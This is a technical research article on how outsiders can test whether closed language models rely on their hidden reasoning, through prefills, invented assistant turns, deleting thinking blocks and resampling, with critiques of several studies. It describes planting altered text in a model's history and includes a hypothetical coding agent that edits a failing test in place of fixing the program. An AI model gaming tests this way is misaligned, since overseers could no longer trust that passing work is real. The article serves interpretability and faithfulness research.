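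With a visible scratchpad, the researcher turns hidden reasoning off and asks the model to show its working before it answers. The model treats the working as part of its reply, but this method is the closest to ordinary reasoning because the model writes every step itself and bases its answer on them. The researcher can only read the working. To change the 24% to 20%, the researcher has to return the working to the model in one of the other three ways.

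An invented assistant turn is a complete earlier message that the model never wrote. The researcher puts the faulty working in that message, adds a user message such as "So what's the answer?", and sends the whole conversation. The model treats the working as something it has already told the user, and can stand by it or correct it.

The researcher can also quote the trace in the user's message. The model then takes it as information from someone else, even if the message says "this is your earlier reasoning". Hao and colleagues compared hints in traces with hints in user messages, and their results suggest that this difference matters.

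Hidden reasoning causes a further problem if it stays on. Let *v* be the altered working in an invented turn or a quotation, and *r* the new hidden trace the model writes after reading it. Then

P(*a* | *q*, *v*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *q*, *v*) · P(*a* | *q*, *v*, *r*)

The model can recalculate 24% of 30% in its hidden reasoning *r* and answer 7.2%, whatever the prefilled working *v* contains. If the answer doesn't change, the researcher can't tell whether the model ignored the faulty working or read and corrected it. With a scratchpad, the hidden reasoning comes first, so the model may use the visible steps only to write up a conclusion it has already reached. Both substitutes work best with hidden reasoning turned off.

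### How Claude's prefills ended

Anthropic used to recommend prefills. Its page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, still online in November 2025, tells developers to end a request with the opening words of Claude's reply. In one example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefill says that Claude doesn't have one but would pick green "because", leaving Claude to supply the reason. Most uses were more practical, such as starting the reply with an opening brace so that Claude skips the introduction and produces structured data. The page calls prefilling a "unique ability" of Claude's users, so Anthropic apparently didn't think its competitors offered it.

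The colour example is a small experiment on reasoning, because it fixes the conclusion and leaves the model to justify it. A researcher could also fix the first half of an argument and see which conclusion the model reaches.

Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accept a prefill only when thinking is off. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic's API rejects prefills with a 400 error whether thinking is on or off. In its guide to Fable 5.1, Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. This is a reasonable way to control a reply's format, but it can't make Claude continue from a particular half-finished sentence.

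### Which models can answer without hidden reasoning

The table combines the prefill rule with the settings for turning thinking off, as Anthropic described them in late November 2026.

| Claude models | Can users turn thinking off? | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes, off by default | Accepted with thinking off |
| Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, off by default | Rejected |
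| Sonnet 5 | Yes | Rejected |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | Rejected |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Only thinking before the reply, except at the two highest effort levels | Rejected |
| Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | No | Rejected |

With Sonnet 5.5's "between_tools" setting, Claude answers without thinking first but still writes progress updates between tool calls. If the request includes no tools, the response is only text, so the setting is good enough for a scratchpad experiment on a maths problem.

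A researcher could run the television problem on Haiku 5.5 in two requests. In the first, they turn thinking off and ask for the working and the answer. In the second, they send the working back as an earlier assistant message, with 24% changed to 20% and the answer removed, and ask for the answer. Haiku 5.5 runs the prefix check, but the check has nothing to reject because the conversation contains no thinking blocks. With the same procedure, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 could still do hidden reasoning before each reply.

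Developers can still get answers without thinking from some models that always have it on, by forcing the model to call a particular tool. Anthropic says that a forced response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Fable 5 accepts forced calls. A researcher could define a tool that only records an answer, or one with a field for the working followed by a field for the answer. This exception is also disappearing, as Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all reject forced calls.

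On the remaining models, Claude chooses whether to think and may skip thinking on a simple request, which leaves the response without a thinking block. Collecting only those responses would give a sample without hidden reasoning, but the problems in it would be ones that are easy for Claude, where written steps are least likely to matter.

Asking for visible reasoning can also lead to a refusal. Anthropic warns that the API may refuse requests that try to draw out the model's internal reasoning in its answer on Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The response to a refused request gives the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells users to read the summaries in the thinking blocks instead.

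Asking a model to show the steps of a calculation is presumably acceptable, because people ask for worked solutions all the time, but asking it to repeat its hidden trace word for word presumably isn't. Many research prompts fall between these, such as "write down everything you considered before answering". Researchers who use such prompts should count refusals for each wording, because a difference in refusal rates would distort the comparison.

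### Prefills at OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published a rule about prefills, so the best evidence comes from testing them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter to send unfinished replies, such as "I prefer coffee because I", to 75 combinations of model and provider. The models came from 14 companies, including OpenAI and Google. A model passed a test if it completed the sentence, and failed if it started again with a greeting or repeated the opening. It had to pass all three tests.

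Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash passed, which shows that both accepted prefills in visible text in the first half of 2026, at least through the provider the team used. It doesn't show that Google's newer models do, or that any Gemini model accepts a prefill in its hidden reasoning.

The study's final set includes no OpenAI models. The paper names only the models that passed both tests, so an OpenAI model could have passed this one and failed the later one. But OpenAI doesn't document a way to make its closed reasoning models continue an unfinished reply, and no one has published a successful attempt. Until researchers have tried it, they should assume it doesn't work.

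Inventing an assistant turn is much easier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow it. A sample request in Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 includes an invented turn in which the assistant asks how it can help with a customer's headphone order. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 conversations containing assistant messages from other models, and Chua and Evans planted an answer in an earlier turn of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

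### Do models notice?

All of these methods assume that the model accepts the inserted text as its own. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested this assumption in June 2026. They use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell its own past text from text that someone else has inserted or edited.

The team needed questions on which a model has a steady opinion but no strong reason to defend it. If a researcher makes a model's earlier message endorse a crime, the model may object to the crime without detecting that someone else wrote the message. So the team had GPT-5 write questions about everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and removed duplicates, leaving 1,527. They put each question in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times.

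Of the 75 combinations, 23 passed the test with unfinished sentences; elsewhere the paper counts these as 22 models. The team then kept only the eight models with at least 327 stable preferences, the number needed to reliably distinguish a 60% rate from chance.

- From Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.
- From Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B.
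- From two Chinese companies: the open-weight Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

The researchers altered the conversation in three ways. Suppose a model prefers indie games to blockbusters. In the first test, they prefilled a thinking section that leaned towards blockbusters and stopped mid-sentence. In the second, they prefilled about 25 words of an answer that praised blockbusters. In the third, they invented a complete earlier turn in which the model chose blockbusters, followed by a user message asking for one final answer. They also ran versions in which the inserted text argued for the model's real preference.

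A model counted as resisting if its final answer went against the inserted text. It counted as detecting the change if it answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own. It had to answer this question immediately, without reasoning.

#### Results for Claude Opus 4.5

When the altered text was reasoning for the option it didn't prefer, Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases and had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%. It raised no false alarms on unaltered replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

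balanced accuracy = ½ × (altered replies flagged + unaltered replies accepted)

Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Opus accepted all of the unaltered replies, so its score of 67.6% means it flagged about 35% of the altered ones, at least when it had to answer at once.

Noticing and resisting were nearly uncorrelated across all eight models (0.08). The table shows how often Opus did one without the other, as a percentage of cases.

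| What the researchers altered | Flagged the text but went along with it | Resisted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Opening of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| An earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

For visible reasoning, these figures imply that Opus did both in about 24% of cases and neither in about 40%. So if an answer stays the same after an edit, a researcher can't assume either that the model spotted the edit or that it ignored the text. Opus often returned to its usual preference without comment. In one case, the inserted text praised colour-coded folders. Opus completed the sentence with "cannot match", then wrote that it would actually lean towards text labels.

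The selection of questions makes this more likely. A model that gave the same answer to seven wordings has an unusually firm preference, and every model resisted the inserted text more often when it opposed that preference. For Opus, the odds of resisting were about 32 times as high. An inserted argument might change the answer more often on questions where the model is less sure.

#### Visible text, and no hidden reasoning

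None of the closed models lets users prefill its hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off and put the altered thinking in the visible reply. They list this as a limitation because a thinking tag in visible text isn't equivalent to a native trace. The three open-weight models in the final set aren't reasoning models, so the main results probably include no edits to native reasoning. The 67.6% figure measures how well Opus detects foreign text in its answer when that text resembles reasoning.

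Opus may have detected the altered reasoning because of the thinking tag itself. The team had another model sort Opus's explanations of its verdicts. In the 1,246 cases where Opus detected altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd format or structure. The team attribute this mainly to the visible thinking tag, which Opus rarely writes when answering a casual question. When the altered text was the opening of an answer, 77% of explanations mentioned a style that didn't sound like Opus, and only 21% mentioned structure.

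These are the model's own accounts of how it decided, so they aren't conclusive. One unaltered reply in the paper also has a visible thinking section. If most control replies did, the tag alone can't explain why Opus flagged the altered ones and none of the controls. Still, a cue that exists only in the substitute could make a model more suspicious of edits there than of edits to its real trace.

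The result also depends on how the researchers ask. When Opus could reason before it answered, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning. It did worse when the question didn't mention a "prefill attack". A warning at the start of the conversation raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45, but also made it abandon its genuine earlier answers more often. Ordinary experiments don't include a warning, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to what a model notices unprompted, though the higher rates suggest that it had the information it needed to detect the changes.

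Researchers who want an edit to go unnoticed can most easily control its wording. When a different model had reworded the inserted text, the odds that a Claude model flagged it were about 5 to 23 times as high, depending on the model, while resistance hardly changed. Having the tested model write its own altered text should therefore reduce detection, but it won't weaken the model's tendency to follow its usual preference.

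#### Long transcripts and stray tags

Wang and colleagues also used conversations closer to those in safety testing. In one test, earlier assistant messages described harmful actions, and Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. Opus may disown anything harmful, including messages it wrote. The team couldn't measure how often it wrongly disowned its own messages because they had no comparable transcripts in which Opus really had behaved that way.

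They next collected 17,835 harmless transcripts of chats and programming tasks, some by the tested model and some by others. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own programming work and close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

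Part of the apparent skill came from a software fault. The team ran the tests with Inspect, AISI's evaluation program, which added hidden "content-internal" tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for deciding that it hadn't written the text, and its rates changed substantially once the team removed them. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, not in the normal transcript view. Anyone who inserts text into a model's history should check the raw requests for such differences before attributing a result to the inserted words.

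A more controlled test kept each conversation the same but replaced one assistant message with another model's. When asked, several of the 14 models could detect the replacement at above-chance rates, and Opus 4.6 did best. But when the models were only asked to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Text that a model didn't write may affect it even if its reply doesn't mention the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain open-weight models are about the next token, using the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain. Each of five large models had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in models with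 about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion.

The models could also report prefills when asked, but this ability seems to use a different internal mechanism. A model might therefore become less certain when it reads unfamiliar text, even if it would identify that text as its own when asked. This matters most for experiments that measure confidence, because replacing a sentence with another model's wording could lower confidence even if the meaning stays the same. Substituting another model's paraphrase, with no planted error, would measure this effect.

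### Answers with thinking on and off

A model may accept visible text as its own without using visible reasoning the way it uses hidden reasoning. A direct test would put the same altered step in an open-weight model's native trace, its visible reply and the user's message in turn, and compare the answers. Apart from Hao and colleagues' small comparison of traces and user messages, no one seems to have done this. Two other studies help, but neither settles the question.

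Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied whether models notice impossible statistics. In one scenario, the model has to estimate what percentage of its customers a company keeps, but four sources in a workplace chat disagree. An analyst says 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 accounts, which is far too narrow for a sample of that size. The other sources say 45%, 48% and 45%.

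The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others, which is 46%. An estimate of 60.5% is halfway between 46% and 75%, so the influence is 0.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw the analyst's claim alone and had to review it, it identified the impossible interval every time. In the group chat, the impossible statistics influenced it almost as much as valid ones did.

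Users can turn thinking on and off in four of the models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the open-weight Qwen3 32B. The table shows how much more influence the analyst had with a description of sound methods, including valid statistics, than with a bare claim.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
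| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Impossible statistics influenced all four models about as much as valid ones in both modes. Pradhan and Goley report that the difference never exceeded 0.03, although another table in their paper shows a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5. Either figure is small next to the 0.53 that the methods and statistics added. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the weakness exists before reasoning begins and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

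This is encouraging for studying the behaviour with thinking off, but it doesn't validate visible scratchpads. The models were instructed to give the estimate first and explain it afterwards. With thinking off, they wrote no reasoning before the estimate, so the study compares hidden reasoning with no reasoning. The similar results also don't show that the models leave hidden reasoning unused when it is available. Two different processes can produce the same mistake, and for Qwen the effect of the methods and statistics was twice as large with thinking on. Pradhan and Goley made no edits to the closed models' reasoning that could show whether the models used it.

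They did read traces, and found that these sometimes contained doubts about the interval even though the model went on to use the figure. For this scenario, they put the share of traces with such doubts at 15.4% for Opus and 29.4% for Sonnet. But the Claude traces were summaries, so the true shares could be higher.

### Deleting steps from visible answers

Basu and Chakraborty (March 2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, come closer to an editing experiment. They reported results for 16 models, including closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and described their method as needing only API access. They asked each model to think step by step in its reply. They then split the reply into sentences, deleted one at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

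They did this by pasting the remaining sentences into a new user message, together with the original question. For film reviews, the message asked whether the review was positive or negative "based on this reasoning". The model therefore read an incomplete argument from the user and gave a new answer. They never removed a step from a closed model's hidden trace, or from a reply it was still writing. They don't report turning hidden reasoning off, so a reasoning model could have filled in the missing steps there.

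A reply with *n* steps needed 2*n* + 3 further requests: *n* with one step missing, *n* with one step alone and three with the steps in random order. Necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of single steps that were enough to reproduce it. The overall score is

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

These are the results for film reviews from four closed models.

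| Model | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 0.013 |
| Grok-4, reasoning version | 1.4 | 96.8 | 0.000 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 0.869 |

Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning of the first three models decorative and that of o4-mini genuine, but neither conclusion is well supported. A film review usually makes its verdict obvious, and the full review was still in the prompt. A model that can classify the review directly will give the same answer whichever step is missing. This result shows that the model doesn't need the user to supply those steps, but it is little evidence of how the model used them when it first wrote them.

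The result for o4-mini is even harder to believe. It reproduced its original answer only 1.6% of the time when given the whole review and one step of its own working. With two possible answers, guessing would have matched about half the time, so o4-mini would have had to pick the opposite answer almost every time to score 1.6%. More likely, many replies contained no answer that the researchers' program could read, and the program counted these as changes. o4-mini's hidden reasoning may have used up the length limit before it wrote anything visible.

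The paper includes a confirmed case of a similar fault. On a test of sorting news stories into topics, an early version of the program misread Claude's longer replies and put its necessity at 73%. The corrected figure was 3.5%. A similar fault may explain why Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 0% when it had to classify film reviews with a one-word reply. Basu and Chakraborty take this score as proof that the model can't work without written steps, but random guessing between the two possible answers should get about half right. A separate count of missing answers would settle both cases.

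The paper also considers whether low necessity might mean that a model has several independent routes to an answer, so losing one step doesn't matter. It argues that with *k* routes, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality gives at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to make every single step unnecessary, and reading the review directly is already one.

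Basu and Chakraborty offer a proof that their measure captures the causal effect of each step. The proof assumes that the model treats the shortened text as a genuine reasoning trace, and they acknowledge that the estimate is biased if the model recognises the gap and compensates. That assumption is hard to defend when the steps are pasted into a user's message, especially for a model that reasons privately before it replies. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. They approximated this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to 0, but Anthropic no longer allows that setting on Opus 4.7 or later models. A rerun on current Claude models would have to repeat every deletion many times and compare the answer rates with those for the complete reasoning.

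## Which tests can still be run on hidden reasoning

Outsiders can experiment on the hidden reasoning itself, as well as on visible substitutes, by treating each encrypted block as a unit they can't edit. They can leave a block out of a later request, continue from it many times, and choose what the model reads after it. They can also set a token limit that stops the model while it is still reasoning, though this is less useful than it sounds.

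No one seems to have published a study that uses any of these operations to test whether a closed model's answers depend on its hidden reasoning. The nearest thing is *cc compaction*, a set of programs that uses Anthropic's setting for clearing old reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reports how many tokens the setting saves, but not whether the answers change. The experiments described here are therefore untested designs.

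### Leaving out whole blocks

All three companies let users remove a model's earlier reasoning and keep the visible conversation.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a beta setting called clear_thinking_20251015. The server removes thinking from earlier turns before the conversation reaches Claude, but the user's own copy stays the same. The "keep" value sets how many recent turns retain their thinking, including the current one. If the user has just asked a new question, a value of 1 clears the thinking from every earlier turn, while "all" clears none. The API response includes the number of turns cleared and tokens removed. Clearing thinking this way never makes the remaining blocks fail the prefix check.

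The defaults could easily spoil an experiment. If a request uses the setting but omits "keep", the value defaults to 1, whereas a request without the setting gets the model's own default, which on the newest models keeps everything. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting "keep" to "all" in the condition that keeps the reasoning.

In a longer conversation, they can remove the reasoning in stages. Suppose there are four finished turns and a new question. A value of 5 keeps all the thinking, 4 clears the first turn's, 3 clears the first two turns', and so on down to 1, which clears all four. Comparing the answers at each value shows what each turn's reasoning adds when the later reasoning is still there.

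OpenAI's reasoning.context setting has the same effect. With Gemini, researchers have to leave out the thought signatures by hand, which Google allows for text and for earlier turns.

These controls work only on finished turns. By then the model has already given its answer, so deleting the reasoning can only affect what it writes next. In the television problem, a researcher could use deletion to test whether a follow-up answer depends on the hidden reasoning, but not whether the original answer of 7.2% did.

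Before running a full experiment, it would be sensible to check that the reasoning is actually deleted. The researcher could ask the model to choose a three-digit number, keep it secret and reply only "ready", then ask for the number in a second turn. They could send the second request 100 times with the reasoning from the first turn kept and 100 times with it removed. If the model wrote its choice in that reasoning, nearly all the runs that keep it should give the same number. The numbers in the other runs should vary more, but they probably won't be fully random, because language models tend to favour certain numbers.

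### Branching after a finished block

Researchers can also continue a saved conversation many times from the same point, by resending the same history or, with OpenAI, by referring to the same stored response. This passes the prefix check because nothing before the existing blocks has changed.

This allows a coarse version of the resampling in *Thought Anchors*. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and in one run it edits the test instead of the program. The researcher restarts that run 100 times from several points and counts how often the agent edits the test again. These numbers are invented:

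| Restart point | Runs that end with an edited test |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 10 of 100 |
| After block 1, its tool call and the result | 12 of 100 |
| After block 2, its tool call and the result | 85 of 100 |

Something in the second step made an edited test likely. A step's contribution is *p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁, where *p*ₖ is the share of restarts after step *k* that end with an edited test. For the second step, this is 0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73.

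However, the step contains more than reasoning. A block that comes before a tool call can't be continued on its own, so every restart after block 2 also includes the tool call and what the tool returned. If the call opened the test file for editing, the call alone might explain the jump. On Claude, the researcher may be able to keep the block and change the tool call after it, but this would need testing.

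Blocks also vary widely in size. One might contain a single remark and the next several thousand tokens of planning, and the decisive sentence could be anywhere inside. Outsiders can't discard runs in which the model rewords what they removed, because they don't know whether a new block repeats the old one.

The method works best for agents that use many tools. If an agent makes 30 tool calls and reasons before each one, the researcher has 30 places to restart, compared with only the beginning and the end when a model solves a maths problem in one long block of reasoning.

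### Different tool results after the same reasoning

Researchers can also use branches to vary what the model reads after its reasoning. In Google's flight example, they could report that the flight is on time in one branch, leaves at 12 PM in another and leaves at 3 PM in a third. The hidden reasoning before the lookup is the same in all three. Anthropic and OpenAI also allow this, as long as the researcher chooses the result before the model reasons about it.

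If Gemini books a taxi for 10 AM whatever time the flight leaves, it might be following a plan in its hidden reasoning, but it might also be misreading the flight time or repeating a habit from training.

The researcher could test whether the earlier reasoning matters by combining different results with deletion, provided the reasoning is in a finished turn. For example, in the first turn, the user describes a journey and asks the model to work out how long it will take, but to reply only "ready". In the second, the user gives the departure time and asks when to book the taxi. The researcher runs this with two departure times, keeping the reasoning in half the runs and deleting it in the other half.

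If the model books the taxi for two hours before departure when it can read its earlier reasoning, and three hours before when it can't, the earlier reasoning evidently affected the booking. If it chooses two hours in both cases, it may have worked out the time again from the description of the journey.

### Why a token limit is not early answering

Every company's API lets users limit how much a model may write. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, so a low limit can stop the model before it has finished reasoning. This isn't enough for an early answering test, which also requires the model to answer from its partial reasoning.

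Anthropic's setting is max_tokens, which it describes as a strict limit. When Claude reaches it, the response ends with the stop reason "max_tokens" and often contains no visible text or only the beginning of an answer. OpenAI's setting is max_output_tokens. If a model reaches this limit, the response has the status "incomplete", and the user may have paid for reasoning without receiving an answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its models. Google's equivalent is maxOutputTokens.

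In the television problem, a researcher doing early answering would cut the trace after the two sentences that restate the figures and before the multiplication. A limit of 60 tokens might stop one run there and another after the multiplication, because the wording of the reasoning changes from run to run. The researcher can't see where each run stopped, so they can't select the ones that stopped in the right place.

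The model also gives no answer when it reaches the limit. To get one, the researcher has to send another request, and the model may reason again before replying, which lets it do the multiplication that the limit prevented. Turning reasoning off for the second request might avoid this, but the newest Claude and GPT models don't allow it.

The unfinished reasoning may not reach the second request. When Claude hits the limit soon after a tool call, the response can end with a placeholder block for the unfinished work, whose only readable text is a notice that the response was interrupted. Anthropic tells users to return the turn unchanged and add a new user message. It doesn't say whether Claude can then read its partial reasoning, and the use of "interrupted" in place of a summary suggests that it may not be able to. OpenAI's advice for an incomplete response is to allow more tokens.

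#### Thinking budgets

Some older models offer a separate limit on reasoning, after which they answer. On Claude models up to the 4.6 generation, this limit is called a thinking budget. AWS's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, so a model can use fewer or more reasoning tokens than the budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar limit.

A reasoning budget is closer to early answering, but the model writes a new trace each time instead of having an existing one cut short, and it may approach the problem differently. Claude's minimum budget is also longer than the whole solution to the television problem. Budgets can show whether more reasoning improves answers on average, but not at what point in a particular trace the model settled on its answer.

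#### Runs that finish early

Researchers who compare accuracy at different token limits also have to decide what to do with missing answers. If they count these as wrong, accuracy will rise with the limit simply because more runs finish. If they exclude them, the runs left at a low limit are those where the model needed little reasoning, probably because the problems were easier. Neither method measures what the model would have answered from a partial trace.

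### A worked deletion experiment

Deleting earlier reasoning is the most promising of these tests because all three companies provide a way to do it. All numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher writes 200 two-turn tasks. The first turn should make the model work out something that its visible reply doesn't reveal. For the television problem, the first question could be whether more than 5% of the people have at least four televisions, with instructions to answer only yes or no. The second could be how many people in a town of 5,000 would have at least four. The correct answer is 360, or 7.2% of 5,000. The model probably wrote 7.2% in its hidden reasoning, but its visible answer was just "yes".

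The researcher runs the first turn of each task once, saves it, and then sends the second question twice, once with the earlier reasoning and once without. Both requests have the same visible history, so differences in the first turn can't affect the comparison.

| | Correct without earlier reasoning | Wrong without earlier reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with earlier reasoning | 132 | 24 | 156 |
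| Wrong with earlier reasoning | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model gets 78% of tasks right when it can read its earlier reasoning and 70% when it can't. With the reasoning removed, it failed 24 tasks it had got right and solved 8 it had got wrong, a net loss of 16 correct answers.

Because each task appears in both conditions, only the 32 tasks whose results changed contribute to the difference. With *b* tasks lost, *c* gained and *n* tasks in total, the standard error is

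SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(32 − 16² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.0277

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be quite small or fairly large.

If the researcher had used a separate set of 200 tasks for each condition instead of pairing them, the same percentages would give an interval from about −0.6 to 16.6 points, which includes zero.

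A model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time by chance, so the 24 lost tasks aren't necessarily the ones that depended on the earlier reasoning. Chance also explains some of the 8 gains. To measure this, the researcher could run the condition with the reasoning twice and count the tasks whose result changes between the two runs. To identify individual tasks that depend on the reasoning, they would need to repeat each condition many times per task.

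#### What the eight points mean

In this example, having the earlier reasoning improved later answers by about 8 points. The result doesn't show which part of the reasoning helped. It also doesn't show that the reasoning contained the missing figure, since a longer context might help for other reasons.

A good control would replace the deleted reasoning with unrelated reasoning of about the same length. This isn't possible on the newest Claude models or GPT-6.2, because they reject or drop reasoning from a different conversation. It might work on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which have no prefix rule, or on an earlier Claude model with an older Anthropic account. The researcher can match the lengths without reading the text, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens and Anthropic's token counter shows how much a conversation shrinks after its reasoning is cleared.

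Models that normally keep their earlier reasoning may also perform worse without it simply because the history differs from what they usually receive, as when a "yes" appears with no reasoning before it. Strange text in edited traces causes the same problem, although removing a block should be less disruptive than adding a sentence the model would never write.

### How renewed reasoning hides an effect

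After the researcher deletes the hidden 7.2%, the model can still read the original question, so it can multiply 24% by 30% again in its new reasoning and then take 7.2% of 5,000. The second answer is correct whether the researcher keeps or deletes the figure, even though the model would have used the figure if it had been kept.

Suppose that without any chance to redo its reasoning, the model would lose *d* percentage points, and that it successfully redoes the missing work in a share *s* of those cases. Then, roughly,

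observed difference = *d* × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.75, the 8-point difference in the example corresponds to a *d* of 32. If *s* is close to 1, the difference almost disappears, however much the model normally uses its earlier reasoning. The researcher measures only the difference and doesn't know *s*.

Anthropic's warning that dropped blocks can increase token use suggests that models redo the removed work. Researchers should record both the number of tokens the model writes in the second turn and whether its answer is correct. If accuracy stays the same but the model writes twice as much after deletion, the earlier reasoning was probably saving it work.

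One way to reduce the problem is to limit reasoning equally in both conditions. On supported GPT-6 and later models, users can lower the reasoning effort for the second turn without altering the start of the conversation, and some Claude models accept a new effort level for a single message. Lower effort doesn't guarantee less reasoning on every task, so users still need the token counts.

Turning reasoning off in the second turn would make the test stricter. Claude Haiku 5.5 allows this at most of its effort levels, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject it. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude can still read its old reasoning when the user turns reasoning off between turns, but the secret-number check would show whether it can.

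Researchers can also choose tasks that are hard to redo. Asking the model to pick a random number is ideal, because it cannot recalculate the number later. Such tasks show that a model can retrieve information from its old reasoning, but they are less informative about ordinary problem solving. A long search through many possibilities would be a more realistic compromise, particularly if the visible reply includes only a small part of what the model found.

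### Which open-model tests remain

The table covers the latest models for which each company documents the rules in detail. "Possible" means an outsider can run essentially the same test. "Approximate" means a documented control changes something similar. "Blocked" means there is no documented way to run the test. Visible substitutes don't count, because they leave the hidden reasoning unchanged.

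| Test on open models | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Blocked: limit gives no answer | Blocked: limit gives no answer | Blocked: limit gives no answer |
| Planting a mistake | Blocked: signature check | Blocked: encrypted item | Blocked: encrypted signature |
| Rewording the trace | Blocked: can't read or replace text | Blocked: can't read or replace text | Blocked: can't read or replace text |
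| Replacing the trace with filler | Blocked: can't insert filler | Blocked: can't insert filler | Blocked: can't insert filler |
| Deleting chosen sentences | Blocked: whole blocks only | Blocked: whole items only | Blocked: whole signatures only |
| Removing the whole trace | Approximate: finished turns only | Approximate: finished turns only | Approximate: not on current function calls |
| Adding a line to the trace | Blocked: no write access | Blocked: steering arrives as a user's instruction | Blocked: no write access |
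| Having another model continue | Approximate: finished blocks from some Claude models | Approximate: finished items, same family | Blocked: no documented transfer |
| Resampling from a sentence | Approximate: after finished steps | Approximate: after finished steps | Approximate: after finished steps |
| Deleting an idea until it stops returning | Blocked: can't detect the idea | Blocked: can't detect the idea | Blocked: can't detect the idea |
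| Transplanting reasoning from a similar problem | Blocked: prefix check | Blocked: prefix rule | Approximate: no documented check, untested |
| Removing a hint but keeping the reasoning | Approximate: one-turn system message | Approximate: delete the hint's message | Approximate: no documented check, untested |
| Changing evidence after the reasoning | Possible: new tool result | Possible: new tool result | Possible: new tool result |

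Outsiders can fully run only one test, and it doesn't alter the reasoning. Tests that require choosing a sentence are either blocked or work only at the boundaries between steps.

Having another model continue the work is harder to interpret when the reasoning is hidden. Von Recum and colleagues switched models 30% of the way through a trace, when much of the problem was still unsolved. A closed model returns its hidden reasoning as a finished block, which may already contain the answer. A researcher could still compare how well Fable 5.2 answers a follow-up question with and without the hidden reasoning of Haiku 5.5. If the reasoning helps, Fable can use something that Haiku wrote, but the researcher won't know whether that was a useful method or the solution itself.

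Older models without a prefix check should also allow transplants. They are the best candidates for a first study, though results from them might not apply to newer models.

### Null results and unwritten reasoning

Suppose the model had answered 156 of the 200 tasks correctly in both conditions and had written about the same number of tokens in each. These results wouldn't establish that the model ignores its earlier reasoning, because it might have used the earlier figure when it was available and, when it wasn't, recalculated it without writing the calculation down.

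Trace edits on open-weight models have the same problem, but researchers can often force those models to answer and measure how well they do without the deleted text. Outsiders can screen tasks in a similar way with Haiku 5.5 by asking the second question with thinking off and no first turn. If the model answers correctly, the task is a poor test of whether it needs its earlier reasoning. They can't run this check on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, where reasoning is always on.

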